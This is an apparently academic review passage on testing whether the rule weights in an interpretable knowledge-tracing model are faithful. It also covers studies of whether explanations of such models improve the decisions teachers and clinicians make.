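Defenders of rule weights can accept that another training run might have produced different ones. The pupil's prediction comes from this model, where the rule's output is one of the numbers in the final sum. Its contribution can therefore be calculated exactly, whereas LIME and SHAP scores depend on an imitation of the network or on a choice of how to represent missing answers. A researcher can also switch the rule off and observe the result, or set its weight by hand if a school disagrees with what the network learned.

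This is good evidence that the rules affect predictions, but it shows only what the rule contributed. Teachers usually want to know how much the pupil's failures contributed, and the recurrent layers also respond to those failures and can offset the rule. Debot and Marra's penalty for relying on the opaque path could reduce this problem. In their image experiments, it also made predictions respond more when someone corrected a named concept.

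### Tests of faithfulness

Suppose three training runs produce models that give the same predictions. A pupil has just failed a quiz three times, and without those failures the logit would have been 0.4 in every model. These numbers are also invented.

| | Rule has the whole effect | Rule and recurrent layers share it | Recurrent layers offset part of it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rule's contribution | −1.2 | −0.6 | −2.0 |
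| Recurrent layers' response to the failures | 0 | −0.6 | +0.8 |
| Prediction | 0.31 | 0.31 | 0.31 |
| Prediction with the rule switched off | 0.60 | 0.45 | 0.77 |
| Prediction without the failures | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.60 |

Switching the rule off measures what the rule does in a particular model, and the result differs in each column. The total effect of the pupil's failures through every path, measured by changing her record, is always the same. For the third model, it would be faithful to say that the "not mastered" rule lowered the prediction by 0.46, but false to say that her three failures did, because they lowered it by only 0.29.

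Hooshyar and colleagues could run the first of these tests on their existing model without more training. They would switch off each rule in turn, including the averaged history, and report how much the predictions change in the cases where that rule applies. The second test needs more care, because an altered record should still be one a real pupil could have produced. Changing one of the three wrong answers to a right one is more realistic than deleting all three.

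A model that responds strongly to such changes may still rely on its opaque path. Debot and Marra point out that a model can react strongly to corrected concepts while its side channel still carries much of the information about the answer. *Towards Reasonable Concept Bottleneck Models* measures this for a whole model by calculating what share of its predictive power comes through the named concepts. Switching off the side channel more often during training raised that share.

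Repeating the training from different random starts would show how much the weights vary. If the contribution of "not mastered" came out between −1.1 and −1.3 in 20 runs, a researcher could reasonably treat it as a stable result of the data and the method. If it ranged from −0.6 to −2.0 with no difference in accuracy, as in the table, the value from any one run would depend largely on the random start. Retraining without the rule is also useful, but it doesn't measure how much the original model relied on the rule. The recurrent layers may learn to replace the missing rule, so accuracy could stay the same even if the rule had a large effect before.

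The best way to check the weights is to use data in which the right answer is known. Researchers could simulate one group of pupils whose logit drops by 1.2 after three failures, and another for whom three failures indicate only low general ability. A trustworthy weight should be near −1.2 for the first group and near 0 for the second. The demonstration in *deepregression* is a test of this kind, and the uncorrected model failed it. The rules that Bauerschmidt and colleagues planted mainly tested whether RULES, which trains without a neural path beside it, found the right conditions.

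### Whether teachers and clinicians judge better

Even a faithful explanation may not improve people's decisions. The most closely related studies test explanations other than rule weights, and their results are mixed.

Khalid, Deriyeva and Paaßen (2025), in *Does Interpretability of Knowledge Tracing Models Support Teacher Decision Making?*, asked 12 teachers to choose tasks for simulated pupils and decide when to stop teaching. The subject was fictional, space travel for camels, so that the teachers could not rely on what they already knew. They worked with deep knowledge tracing (DKT) and two interpretable models, Bayesian knowledge tracing and a regression on past successes and failures. With every model, the teachers saw the pupil's past results and the predicted chance of success on each task. With the interpretable models, they also saw a graph of the pupil's estimated ability.

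The teachers rated the interpretable models as more usable and trustworthy, but their pupils needed about the same number of tasks to reach mastery with all three models. When a program made the choices instead, pupils needed a median of 14 tasks with DKT and 6 with either of the others. The teachers therefore seem to have made up for DKT's weaknesses, perhaps because they could get most of the information they needed from past results. Khalid and colleagues conclude that teachers do not rely on the models alone.

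Higher trust did not prevent mistakes. The teachers stopped too early in 16% of the simulations with Bayesian knowledge tracing, 5% with the regression and 3% with DKT. Each teacher taught three pupils per model, so that is about six, two and one of 36 simulations. These counts are too small to show that an ability graph makes people overconfident, but they are a reason to measure decisions as well as ratings. The models also differed in accuracy, so the study cannot isolate the effect of interpretability.

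Wei, Wang and colleagues (2026) report a more encouraging result in *Beyond Scores*. In a controlled study with 21 trainee teachers, their platform's explanations of a diagnostic model's estimates of pupils' skills helped to reduce errors of assessment. The explanations showed how the model reached its estimate, why it did not reach a different one, and what would have changed it. The study lasted a single session, and Wei and colleagues call the evidence preliminary. They had first interviewed seven experienced teachers, all of whom wanted to know the reasons behind an automatic assessment. Six said they would challenge one that conflicted with their own judgement. Such teachers would need to know what evidence the model used, which they could not learn from a rule weight of −1.2.

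Other studies mostly measure opinions. *KTCF* (2026) cites a user study in which explanations of knowledge-tracing decisions increased trust, credibility and knowledge among students and teachers. In ten interviews reported in *Clinicians' Voice* (2024), clinicians tended to prefer scores for each input over rules. Some thought that rules resembled their own reasoning and helped when they really wanted to understand a prediction, but were better suited to research than to daily practice. Neither result shows that people can tell when a model is wrong.

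*Fool Me Once?* (2024) uses a design that tests this. Its 85 clinical participants received advice from a simulated model that was right 70% of the time, and judged whether each piece of advice was correct. They saw the advice with no explanation, with a highlighted image, with a written explanation, or with both. A similar trial for Responsible-DKT could show teachers the prediction alone, the prediction with the rule that applied, or the prediction with the rule and its measured effect. The trial should include some predictions where the recurrent layers outweigh the rule, because a readable rule is most likely to mislead in those cases.
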